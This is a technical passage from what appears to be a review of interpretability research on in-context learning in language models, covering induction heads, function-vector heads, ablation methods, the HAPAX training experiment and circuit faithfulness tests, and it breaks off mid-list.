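Function-vector heads also depend on other heads. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested Gemma 2 2B on patterns in which the third item repeats the first. With no examples in the prompt, the model was right 1 per cent of the time, and adding a function vector raised this to 86 per cent. When the researchers also disabled nine heads that turn the rule into an answer, accuracy fell to 13 per cent because the model could no longer apply the rule the vector supplied.

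Most function vectors are averages over many prompts, which hides any differences between sets of examples. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) avoids this by computing a separate vector for each prompt.

### Why the two measures disagree

Yin and Steinhardt got the opposite result for the token-loss difference. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap was smaller in larger models.

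Part of the explanation is that ordinary prose repeats many names and phrases, which an induction head can copy. In a set of antonym examples, the answer to the last question usually appears nowhere in the prompt, so the head has nothing to copy.

The rest is arithmetic. Suppose that removing some heads raises the loss at position $t$ by $d_t$. The new token-loss difference is

$$(L_{50} + d_{50}) - (L_{500} + d_{500}) = D + d_{50} - d_{500} .$$

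If removing a head does the same damage at both positions, the damage cancels out, so a head that improves every prediction equally appears to contribute nothing, however large the improvement.

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, measured this damage at each position in models of about 3 billion parameters. They also used exclusion, and the two measures again gave opposite results. Removing function-vector heads raised the loss early in the text and the increase then levelled off, whereas the increase from removing induction heads kept growing with position. In the conventionally trained model, function-vector heads remained more important even late in the text, but induction heads appeared more important by token-loss difference because the damage from removing them grew.

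Kapl and colleagues trained two other models on the same 100 billion tokens. One began with four layers and grew by duplicating layers during training, and the other passed its activations through the same block of eight layers twice. Both relied more on induction heads than the conventional model did, for few-shot tasks and for late tokens. The way a model's layers are built up therefore partly determines how much it depends on induction heads, so a finding from one model may not hold for another of the same depth trained on the same text.

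### Heads that change their function during training

Many function-vector heads start out as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt examined seven Pythia models at different points in training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had scored well on induction early on and then gradually lost that ability. Yin and Steinhardt found no function-vector head that turned into an induction head.

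Yin and Steinhardt consider two explanations. Some heads may first learn induction, a simple mechanism, and later replace it with a more useful one. Alternatively, these heads may do both jobs in the finished model, and their induction scores may fall only because their attention now serves several purposes. The second explanation does not easily explain why removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still does a lot of harm. The first does not account for function-vector heads that never scored highly on induction. An experiment called HAPAX provides a direct test by suppressing induction during training and measuring what still develops.

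### Copying tokens and copying meanings

The induction score that Yin and Steinhardt used detects only the copying of exact tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) searched Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B for heads that copy whole words.

Take "waxwing", the name of a bird, which a tokenizer might split into "w", "ax" and "wing". If a head copies the whole word, its output just before the word should help the model predict the later pieces as well as the first. Feucht and colleagues wrote a line of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then repeated the random tokens on a new line and added "w". They made a second prompt with the same second line but different tokens in the first, so that nothing in it suggested a waxwing. They then copied one head's output, at the token just before the final "w", from the first prompt into the second,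 and measured how much more likely "ax" became. The concept-copying score of a head is the average over 1,024 such words or names:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \Bigl( P(c_2 \mid \text{patched}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{not patched}) \Bigr) ,$$

where $c_2$ is the second token of the word $c$. For token copying, they used random tokens in place of the word and measured the probability of the first one.

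The top heads on the two scores hardly overlapped, and the scores were uncorrelated. To check that the concept heads were not just copying several tokens at a time, Feucht and colleagues repeated the test on the second of several random tokens, and the largest effects were at least three times smaller. Token induction heads attend to the next token to be copied, while concept induction heads tend to attend to the last token of the word, where the model has assembled the word's meaning.

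Feucht and colleagues then removed each kind of head while the model completed vocabulary lists. Each prompt listed ten words and then their counterparts in the same order, and the model had to supply the last counterpart. The counterparts were translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies, and one version used random tokens instead of words. The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B.

| Task | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
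|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | fails | little change |
| Copying English words | little change | little change |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | little change | accuracy falls sharply |

This pattern is called a double dissociation. Removing token heads damaged nonsense copying, while removing concept heads left it intact and damaged translation. A difference in fragility between the two tasks cannot explain both results. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 behaved similarly. The effect of removing token heads was less clear in Pythia, which was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for each of the others.

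A model can copy familiar English words with either kind of head, so removing one kind barely affects its copying. Someone who tested only ordinary English would wrongly conclude that neither kind matters for copying.

With 32 token heads removed, models began to paraphrase text they were supposed to copy. Llama 2 turned "in many cases have caught myself borrowing" into "I have caught myself many times borrowing". Llama 3 rewrote a short Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. Feucht and colleagues chose 32 because it was enough to produce the effect without stopping the copying altogether. They compare the result to deep dyslexia, a condition in which a person may read the word "canary" aloud as "parrot".

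Concept heads also differ from function-vector heads in what they carry. In translation experiments by Feucht and colleagues, concept heads determined which word the model translated, while function-vector heads determined the output language. The experimenters took the outputs of concept heads from a prompt that translated "child" from Spanish to Italian and patched them into a prompt that translated another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child". When they patched function-vector heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model translated the German word into English instead of Russian.

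Concept-copying heads and function-vector heads partly overlap. In both Llama models, the same head had the highest score for both functions. Some of the damage that Yin and Steinhardt attribute to the loss of function-vector heads may therefore come from the loss of concept copying. Their result still counts against exact copying as the main source of few-shot learning, but it is weaker evidence against Olsson and colleagues' broader hypothesis, which included copying by similarity.

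A concept head can copy different information in different contexts even if its weights apply the same operation each time. On the project's website, Feucht and colleagues combine the value and output matrices of the top concept heads and use the result to read the vector for "cardinals". This yields words about sports, Catholicism or birds, depending on the prompt.

### Choosing between earlier continuations

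In ordinary text, many tokens have already appeared several times, followed by a different token each time. For example, if a passage mentions San Antonio and San Francisco and then "San" appears again, an induction head that matches on "San" alone divides its attention between "Antonio" and "Francisco".

Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, studied how models resolve such cases. They took eight random tokens, put them in four different orders, and repeated each order eight times in a shuffled sequence. The token that follows a given token depends on the current order, which the model has to work out from the preceding tokens. Saanum and colleagues call the order a latent context because nothing in the text labels it.

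Three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, learned to predict these sequences. Some induction heads in the later layers increasingly attended to successors from the correct order, while those in earlier layers did not. When Saanum and colleagues removed all the induction heads, the two smaller models did no better than chance and the largest did much worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. Induction heads are therefore very important for this task, even though large models can do without many of them on few-shot tasks.

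The team also tested sentences in which only the meaning identifies the right continuation. One prompt mentions both cities, connects the Alamo with San Antonio, and ends with "After seeing the Alamo I realized how much I liked San". An induction head that had adapted to the artificial sequences attended more to "Antonio", while one that had not adapted divided its attention about equally. This difference held on average over 16 sentences, each in two versions. The test shows where the heads attend, but not whether the model's answer depends on those heads.

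Saanum and colleagues trained probes on the output of each attention head to find the source of the information about latent contexts. Probes on some heads could decode whether the current order was the same as the previous one. When the researchers removed one of these "context matching heads", which always attends one token back, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to successors of the current token, but almost completely lost its preference for the right context.

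In the two-layer circuit, removing the previous-token head would have stopped the matching. Here, other heads presumably still supplied information about the preceding token. The removed head was passing on information about the wider context, possibly as one of a series of heads that each move information one step forward. Saanum and colleagues found signs of the same circuit in four other models.

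Induction heads that pass the same test can also behave differently on other text. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, gave Qwen2.5 1.5B a phrase from *Richard III* seven times in a row. Within one layer, one induction head attended mostly to the latest repetition, another to the first, and another to all of them about equally. When they scrambled the third repetition, two heads gave it almost no attention. The usual test with two copies of a random sequence cannot reveal these differences, because each token has only one earlier occurrence.

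The position of the earlier occurrence matters too. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) repeated one token at intervals among random tokens and measured the probability that models gave to each of its successors, the tokens that had followed it. Some models favoured successors near the start of the prompt and others favoured those near the end. In four transformers of 7 to 9 billion parameters, they then removed the top 1, 10, 50 or 100 induction heads. In 13 of the 16 combinations of model and number of heads, this lowered the successors' probability more than removing the same number of random heads. The median difference was only about 0.00004, but the test spreads probability over many possible tokens.

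In a second experiment, five short sequences shared a middle token, and an extra cue showed which sequence the model should complete. Without the induction heads, models often spread probability over the endings of the wrong sequences. Removing 50 or 100 random heads sometimes also disrupted the predictions, so the results of the largest removals are harder to interpret.

### Backup heads and the choice of replacement

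Removing a head measures what the rest of the model can do without it. Suppose the right token leads its nearest rival by 4 points, and two heads each add 3 points to that lead. Removing either head cuts the lead to 1, so the answer stays the same, but removing both puts the right token 2 points behind, so the answer changes. Testing the heads one at a time would make both look unimportant. Olsson and colleagues raised this problem in 2022, and it may be particularly serious in models grown by duplicating layers. In the one that Kapl and colleagues trained, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads.

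Backup heads make removal experiments harder to interpret because they contribute more when another head is missing. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that removing three induction heads from Llama 3.1 8B improved its performance on surface-level patterns. The results on patterns of meaning suggested that the model could compensate for losing some induction heads.

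Yin and Steinhardt removed up to a fifth of all heads, so remaining induction heads are unlikely to explain their result. But they excluded the strongest function-vector heads from removal, and many of these also perform some induction. These heads could have partly compensated for the ones removed.

The result can also depend on what replaces the missing output. We can write a head's output on a given input as

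$$a = \bar a + (a - \bar a) ,$$

where $\bar a$ is its average over some set of inputs. Zero ablation removes both parts. Later layers have learned to work with the average part present, so its absence can cause damage that has nothing to do with the information the head carried about this input. Mean ablation removes only the second part and keeps the activations closer to normal.

Mean ablation still requires a choice of inputs to average over. A function vector consists of average head outputs on one task, so replacing a head's output with its average on that same task would leave the task information in place. Yin and Steinhardt averaged over their whole collection of tasks, and Feucht and colleagues averaged over unrelated documents. Yin and Steinhardt also repeated their few-shot experiments, replacing the heads' outputs first with zeros and then with the outputs of randomly chosen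 heads, and reached the same conclusion both times.

### Mechanisms spread over many components

Luick (2024), in *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs*, studied induction without selecting any heads. He wrote a sequence of 64 random tokens twice, slightly shrank the vector of one token in the first copy, and measured how much the residual stream changed at every later position. If the model performs induction, the change should be largest one step before the same token in the second copy, because the model predicts that token there.

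Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and GPT-2 XL all showed this signature. In early layers, the largest response was generally at the second occurrence of the token itself, and it moved one step earlier in the middle layers. In Gemma, most of this shift happened in the second half of the network, while in Llama the peak moved back and forth several times before settling. The shape of the response was the same for perturbations of very different sizes.

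The models therefore share the behaviour but build it up differently. Across Gemma as a whole, attention layers and MLPs contributed about equally to the signal. A search restricted to attention heads would miss the MLPs' contribution, although an MLP may only amplify what a head has copied. The experiment used only random tokens, so it doesn't show whether the same layers are responsible in ordinary text.

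A single function can also be split among several heads. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examined prompts in which every sum is one too high, as in "1+1=3". Several heads jointly represented the rule "add one", with each head raising and lowering the scores of different digits. Removing one head would remove a part of the rule that doesn't make sense on its own.

Attention superposition is a more general version of this problem, in which a model spreads one attention feature (a rule for what information to move and where) over several heads, and each head takes part in many features. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a dictionary of 100,000 attention features on an 18-layer model and let each feature use any combination of the heads in a layer. When they restricted each feature to a single head, they usually needed two to four times as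 many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret.

Jermyn and colleagues also found that features can extend across layers. A dictionary trained on two layers together needed about half as many active features as two separate dictionaries. They describe these results as preliminary. Removing heads is probably a better guide to copying than to most other behaviour, since their induction features relied mainly on heads already known to perform induction.

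### Heads that oppose each other

Heads that carry the same kind of information can also push the answer in opposite directions. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave three Pythia models prompts with four examples such as "3,5,A", where a hidden rule about the two numbers determines whether the label is A or B. Some of the heads that responded to the examples supported the right answer (Wang calls these "writers"), while others suppressed it ("cancellers").

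Wang measured how removing each group changed the log ratio of the probabilities of the right and wrong answers. For one type of rule in the 410-million-parameter model, removing the writers changed this quantity by −0.25, removing the cancellers changed it by +0.29, and removing both changed it by about zero. Removing them only together would therefore have suggested that they had no effect.

Zeroing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and rule type, but the models were not good at the task. In the case above, accuracy rose from 54.6 to 61.4 per cent, while guessing at random would score about 50 per cent.

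The results here depended on the replacement used. Zeroing the writers lowered accuracy in all six cases, while replacing them with their average outputs lowered it for one type of rule and raised it for the other. The results also depended on the measure. In one case, zeroing both groups moved the average log ratio towards the wrong answer but increased accuracy by 8.4 points. This can happen because accuracy depends only on whether the right answer scores higher than the wrong one, and a small change can reverse a close decision.

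The same heads can help on one task and hurt on another. Wang took a group of cancellers from one of the rule tasks and tested it on two word tasks. The group still suppressed the right answer when the model had to name a country's capital, but supported it when the model had to give an antonym.

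## Changing the training: does in-context learning need induction?

Removing heads from a trained model shows which heads the model uses, but not which ones it needed in order to learn. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads. If function-vector heads can only develop that way, a model that never learned induction would lack them too, even though removing induction heads after training does little harm. Conversely, a trained model may rely on induction heads for a task it would have learned another way if induction had been unavailable.

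Barez and colleagues note that removing a head shows only that the model needs it at that point in training. They also describe a case in which one ability did build on an earlier mechanism. When researchers suppressed attention to syntax in a model that fills in blanked-out words, the grammatical ability that normally follows it developed later than usual.

Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer could perform induction. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and the abrupt improvement came earlier in deeper models. This suggests that making induction easier is enough to produce the improvement. To test whether induction is necessary, researchers have to make it harder to learn and see which other abilities fail to develop.

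### Training without a reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, did this with a method called HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. Ordinary training adjusts a model to lower its loss on every token. HAPAX leaves out, or masks, the loss on tokens that an induction head could have predicted. If $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, the masked positions are

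$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some } i < j \,\} .$$

HAPAX therefore masks a token if the same pair, that token and the one before it, has already appeared in the model's context. Training minimises the average loss over the set $\mathcal{U}$ of all other positions:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{U}|} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{U}} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) .$$

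In "the red boat passed the red buoy", with one token per word, HAPAX masks the loss on the second "red" because "the red" has occurred before. The second "the" and "buoy" still count toward the loss because "passed the" and "red buoy" are new. The model still reads the masked tokens and can use them to predict later ones.

At "buoy", an induction head would have wrongly promoted "boat". It would make the same kind of error wherever a token counts towards the loss and the preceding token has occurred before, because a different token followed that earlier occurrence. HAPAX therefore removes the reward for correct copying but keeps the penalty for incorrect copying, so training discourages copying altogether.

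*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) defines frequency as the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token, and reliability as the share of those repeats that have the same successor as before. If four of ten tokens are repeats and two of those four have the same successor, the frequency is 0.4 and the reliability is 0.5. HAPAX leaves the text unchanged but reduces the reliability to zero on the tokens that count toward the loss.

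Şahin and colleagues trained two models with 1 billion parameters from scratch on 41.7 billion tokens each, one in the ordinary way and one with HAPAX, which masked 13.2 billion of the tokens (31.7 per cent). To measure copying, they gave each model 25 random tokens followed by the first 24 again, and checked whether it predicted the 25th. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66 per cent lower than the ordinary model's. It also did much worse on tasks whose answer is in the prompt. For example, it correctly picked the first of three words 19.1 per cent of the time, compared with 94.9 per cent for the ordinary model.

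To test whether the HAPAX model copied poorly only because it learned from fewer tokens, Şahin and colleagues trained a third model with the same number of masked positions in each context, but chosen at random. After 5,000 of the 19,900 steps, this model repeated random sequences with 93.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 93.7 per cent for the ordinary model and 13.3 per cent for the HAPAX model, so the choice of positions caused the drop. The researchers stopped the control run there for lack of computing power, so it does not show how random masking would have affected other abilities by the end of training.

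The HAPAX model recovered some of its ability to copy later in training. Its copying accuracy was about a seventh of the ordinary model's at step 5,000 and about a third at the end of training. HAPAX therefore tests learning when induction is weak rather than absent.

### What the HAPAX model still learned

The main test used 34 tasks whose answers are not in the question, such as naming a country's capital after five examples. On average, the HAPAX model was right 19.5 per cent of the time and the ordinary model 20.6 per cent.

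Copying can still help on some of these tasks. If a task has only four possible answers, the right one often appears among the five examples. Şahin and colleagues therefore repeated the test with examples whose answers always differed from the correct one. The HAPAX model then scored 22.1 per cent and the ordinary model 15.1 per cent. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent.

| Tasks | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer kept out | HAPAX, answer kept out |
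|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and spelling (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Facts and sequences (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation into English (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classifying passages (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

The seven-point lead in the second test probably exaggerates how much HAPAX improved the underlying abilities. When the correct answer is missing from the examples, any answer copied from them is wrong, which favours a model that has learned not to copy. On sentiment classification, the ordinary model fell from 64.6 to 2.7 per cent, while the HAPAX model rose from 17.4 to 36.8 per cent.

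The tasks on word forms and meanings are better evidence, because they have so many possible answers that keeping one out of the examples hardly matters. The HAPAX model did better there on both tests, for example forming past tenses correctly 78.2 per cent of the time, against 55.3 per cent for the ordinary model. The translation results are less informative, since both models got only about one word in twenty right.

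The main comparison uses one training run for each kind of model, so its significance tests account for chance in the choice of questions but not for differences between training runs. Şahin and colleagues also trained both kinds of model with two more random seeds, on different hardware and with a different number format. In these runs, accuracy with the answer kept out stayed below 3 per cent until about step 3,000, then rose in both kinds of model together. Models with 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 52.4 billion tokens, gave a similar result. HAPAX scored 25.2 per cent on the first test and 30.3 on the second, while the other model scored 23.0 and 18.4.

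Function-vector heads and concept induction heads still developed under HAPAX, and removing the function-vector heads still lowered accuracy. This is evidence that function-vector heads don't have to begin as strong induction heads. They might still need to begin as weak ones, because one of the HAPAX model's 128 heads scored above 0.8 on prefix matching, compared with 12 in the ordinary model.

Some prefix matching may arise without any reward for copying. Şahin and colleagues took an early layer's output, which recorded each token's predecessor, from the partly trained ordinary model and patched it into the untrained version of the same model. The highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122, although the later heads still had random weights. The heads that responded most were among the strongest prefix-matching heads in the trained model.

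The token-loss difference rose abruptly in the ordinary model and got worse in the HAPAX model. When Şahin and colleagues recalculated it using only texts in which induction could predict neither the 50th token nor the 500th, the abrupt rise disappeared and the two models no longer differed significantly. The sudden improvement that Olsson and colleagues linked to in-context learning in general therefore seems to be mostly an improvement in copying.

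A stricter version of HAPAX also masks near-repetitions, such as "National" with and without a space in front, bringing the total masked to 52.5 per cent of tokens. Copying accuracy fell by 89 per cent, and accuracy on the 34 tasks fell to 10.9 per cent, or 12.8 per cent with the answer kept out. These results are harder to interpret, because task accuracy might have fallen from the further loss of induction or from the loss of more than half the training signal. Translation still improved, to 7.9 per cent.

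### Changing the training data

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, reached the opposite conclusion from HAPAX. They estimated how much each training text contributed to induction heads in four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. The most influential texts were highly repetitive, and included XML, LaTeX, computer code and gibberish. They then retrained the models, either ignoring these texts or showing them more often, while changing at most 10 per cent of the data. Induction heads formed later when the models ignored the texts and earlier when they saw them more often, while the same changes to random texts had little effect. In-context learning shifted in the same direction, which Chen and colleagues regard as direct causal evidence that it depends on induction heads.

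However, they measured in-context learning with a version of the token-loss difference. Given the HAPAX results, their experiment mainly shows that induction heads improve copying. Repetitive text could also affect induction heads and the prediction of later tokens separately, and Chen and colleagues accept that an unmeasured common cause is possible. Their models were also small, and Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads matter most for few-shot tasks in small models. Chen and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with the HAPAX results.

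*Patterning* (2026) reports that giving less weight to induction patterns in the training text prevented the induction circuit from forming in a small language model. Chen and colleagues found only a delay, and their models eventually reached similar induction scores whatever the change.

In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tried to encourage induction. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters in four ways. One group was trained only on natural text. The other three were also trained on snippets of 20 random tokens followed by the same tokens, in the same order for one group, in reverse order for another, and in an order chosen by coin toss for the third. Snippets preceded half of the natural texts at first, and this share fell steadily to zero. All models of a given size used the same amount of training computation, about 20 tokens per parameter,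 and most results are averages over three seeds.

In the two smaller models, the snippets produced slightly more induction heads, and produced them in earlier layers. The paper's summary calls the increase in induction activity reliable, but the pattern reversed at 1 billion parameters. At that size, the natural-text model had the earliest clear induction heads, and 12 of its selected heads had positive induction scores, compared with 6 in the model trained with forward repetitions.

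The snippets did not consistently improve few-shot performance. Scores on standard benchmarks hardly differed, and on simple tasks such as capitalising a word or choosing one from a list, the 1-billion-parameter model trained on natural text did best. To test how much each model depended on its induction heads, Sabry and Belz removed the top 2 per cent in each layer, which is one head in models of this size. The table shows the relative change in accuracy on the simple tasks, in per cent.

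| Parameters | Natural text only | With repetitions | With reversals | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6 | −4.9 | −5.3 | −19.2 |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6 | −10.3 | −8.3 | −12.5 |
| 1 billion | −19.5 | −14.5 | −12.9 | −8.7 |

At every size, the models trained only on natural text lost the most accuracy. Encouraging induction therefore did not make models depend more on their strongest induction heads. The figures for the smallest models are noisy, since removing random heads from the natural-text version raised its accuracy by 17 per cent. At 1 billion parameters, random removals changed accuracy by at most 4 per cent, so the differences at that size are more convincing.

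A smaller loss does not necessarily mean that a model uses induction less, since Sabry and Belz suggest that the snippets created backup heads. The snippets also took the place of some natural text. At 1 billion parameters, the models that read them had a perplexity of 14.9 on ordinary text, against 14.1 for the natural-text model. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.)

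### How training builds an induction head

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat and colleagues derive how an induction head forms in a simplified transformer. The model reads $N$ item-label pairs, then one of the items again, and has to give that item's label. The items and labels are new random vectors each time, so the model cannot memorise the answers.

The transformer has two attention layers with one head each, a linear output layer and no MLPs. Each attention layer concatenates its output with its input instead of adding them, so the output and input cannot interfere with each other. If the vectors have $D$ dimensions, the model has $28D^2$ weights, or 114,688 for $D = 64$. Muşat and colleagues prove that training can change these weights in only 19 independent ways, whatever $D$ is.

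The proof uses symmetry. If we rotate all the item vectors together, the data look the same on average, so the average gradient, the direction in which training changes the weights, cannot favour any direction in the space of items. The only square matrices that every such rotation leaves unchanged are multiples of the identity matrix $I$, so each block of weights that compares items with items must be a multiple of $I$. By the same argument, most other blocks must be zero, and those that compare positions must have the form $aI + bM$, where $M$ is a fixed matrix that turns an item's position vector into its label's. The blocks have 19 free numbers in total, and because all the weights start at zero, training stays in this 19-dimensional space.

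When the researchers trained the model, only three of the 19 numbers became large, and together they make up an induction head:

- $\alpha$ makes each label attend to the item before it.
- $\beta$ makes the final item attend to the label that has recorded a matching item.
- $\gamma$ copies that label to the output.

With the other 16 numbers fixed at zero, training followed almost the same course and was slightly faster. The limit of 19 is a theorem, but the finding that three numbers are enough comes from experiment.

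Muşat and colleagues then prove that the three develop in the order $\gamma$, $\beta$, $\alpha$, the reverse of the order in which the finished model uses them. If $T$ is the time a number takes to reach one half, then

$$T_\gamma = \Theta(N), \qquad T_\beta = \Theta(N^2), \qquad T_\alpha = \Theta(N^2) ,$$

where $\Theta(N^2)$ means that the time grows in proportion to $N^2$ when $N$ is large.

Before training, attention is spread evenly, so the second layer returns the average of everything in the context. The right label makes up only $1/(2N+1)$ of this average, but that is enough for copying to help, so $\gamma$ grows first. Matching is harder to learn because the first layer's record of each item is also weaker by a factor of about $1/N$, which makes the gradient on $\beta$ proportional to $1/N^2$. Once $\beta$ has grown, $\alpha$ follows quickly, so an induction head takes about four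 times as long to form when the number of pairs doubles.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The theorem about 19 dimensions requires weights that start at exactly zero, gradients averaged over all possible data, and data with no preferred direction. The proof about timing also assumes that:

- only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ can change
- training is continuous instead of proceeding in steps
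- all items, labels and positions are at right angles to one another
- the question is always about the last pair

Natural text breaks most of these assumptions. Words differ in frequency, and repetitions tend to come close together, which Muşat and colleagues expect to shorten the effective context. The result therefore does not imply that a language model with ten times the context needs a hundred times as long to learn induction.

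Even a slightly larger model can perform induction in more than one way. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes three possible induction circuits in a three-layer transformer. The circuits competed during training, and the winner varied across 12 random seeds.

The theory explains how a model learns induction on a task that can only be solved by finding the matching pair. It therefore cannot show whether other kinds of in-context learning need induction.

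### When the head pattern is misleading

Before settling on HAPAX, Şahin and colleagues tried to suppress induction by penalising prefix-matching attention. The models' prefix-matching scores fell, but they still learned to repeat random sequences. Their heads attended one position away from the usual one and picked up the information there. In a 160-million-parameter model, the researchers instead reset the weights of every head whose score exceeded 0.3, and the model developed three times as many induction heads as usual.

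Although a model can copy without the prefix-matching attention pattern, a head with that pattern can do the opposite of copying. Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the HAPAX model, six lowered the probability of the token they should have copied, compared with two in the ordinary model.

The pattern helps researchers find heads worth investigating, but it is weak evidence that those heads cause an ability. Induction heads and an ability can also appear at the same time without one causing the other, because both may respond to repetition in the data. To support a causal claim, researchers need to prevent the mechanism from forming, check that the behaviour it produces has weakened, and measure the ability in a way that does not reward that behaviour. HAPAX comes closest to this, and its results are evidence against strong induction being necessary for the few-shot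 tasks its models could learn.

### Models trained on far more data

More training data would not overturn that finding, since one model that learns a task with little induction is enough to show that the task doesn't require much of it. But the finding may not extend to abilities that appear only with more training. The 1-billion-parameter HAPAX model was trained on 41.7 billion tokens, while Llama 2 7B was trained on about 2 trillion, nearly fifty times as many. Şahin and colleagues caution that tasks involving more complex reasoning may develop differently.

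The benefit of having an induction circuit can also change during training. In *What Survives the Reset*, researchers built the circuit by hand into an otherwise untrained model with 127 million parameters. After training on 30 million words of English, the model had a perplexity of 70.5, against 88.4 for one that started from random weights. A model that had already trained on English, but whose vocabulary the researchers had reset, reached 70.9, so the circuit alone lowered perplexity about as much as everything the rest of the network had kept from earlier training.

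In a longer run, the pretrained model's advantage peaked at about 30 per cent and shrank once the randomly initialised model had formed its own induction heads. By 100 million words, it had fallen to about 4 per cent. Models seem to learn induction early even without pretraining, so pretraining helps less as training continues.

The HAPAX model's lead on the 34 tasks might shrink too. Part of the lead arises because the ordinary model tends to copy answers from the examples when it should not, and a model trained on trillions of tokens may learn not to do this. The HAPAX model was already regaining the ability to copy by the end of its run. With much more training it might copy well, and the experiment would then no longer test what a model can learn without induction.

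## Comparing circuits across wordings of the same task

A model may use different mechanisms for different wordings of the same task. Researchers usually search for circuits with a template, a fixed sentence pattern whose slots they fill with different names, objects or numbers. This limits unrelated variation in the measurements, but the resulting circuit might explain only how the model handles that template. To check, researchers can test the circuit on other wordings, or search for a new circuit on each wording and compare the circuits.

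### The indirect-object circuit

The standard example is indirect object identification. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should predict "Mary". In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour in GPT-2 Small to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some of these, including several induction heads, detect that "John" is repeated. Inhibition heads use this information to steer the attention of name-mover heads away from "John", and the name-mover heads then copy "Mary" to the output.

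To measure a circuit's faithfulness, let $m$ be the output score of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. Researchers compare this lead in the full model $G$, in a version where only the circuit $C$ works normally, and in a version where nothing does, written $\varnothing$:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)} .$$

Suppose "Mary" leads "John" by 4 in the full model and by 3 in the circuit, and trails by 1 when every connection is disabled. The faithfulness is then $(3+1)/(4+1) = 0.8$. A circuit that matches the full model scores 1. The score can exceed 1 if the circuit gives the right answer a larger lead than the full model does, and it can fall below 0 if the circuit does worse than the model with every connection disabled.

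### When a circuit outperforms the model

The three-step procedure should fail if both names are repeated. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this by inserting "Mary was happy" just before the sentence in which John gives the drink. Another version mentioned Mary three times. They measured faithfulness as the simple ratio $m(C)/m(G)$.

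| Mentions of "Mary" | Lead in full model | Lead in original circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| 2 | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| 3 | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit did well on prompts that its supposed procedure cannot solve, and even outperformed the full model, because of how researchers test circuits. They replace the activation on every connection outside the circuit with an average. In the original prompts only "John" is repeated, so the circuit includes connections from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but none from a second "Mary". When Nainani and colleagues ran the circuit on the new prompts, those heads could register only the repetition of "John", so the test itself effectively ruled out "John", the wrong answer. In the full model, one inhibition head divided its attention about equally between the two repeated names,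 while in the circuit it attended more than twice as much to "John" as to "Mary".

Nainani and colleagues then searched for circuits on the altered prompts. Both new circuits contained all 26 heads and all 110 connections of the original, plus 10 connections for each extra "Mary". The added connections made the circuits worse at the task but more faithful to the full model (0.77 and 0.79), because the full model also partly suppresses "Mary" when the name is repeated.

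This is good evidence that GPT-2 Small reuses the circuit, although the test was fairly mild. The new prompts insert something into the original sentence pattern, and all the results come from one small model. Sentence structure may also matter, since the model did better when "Mary" came before "John", and one early head attended mainly to whichever name came first.

### Thirty-two variants of four tasks

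Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, ran a much broader test on GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks:

- Indirect objects (7 variants), which changed the order of the names, used the passive, added a third person or replaced the names with "Person X" and "Person Y".
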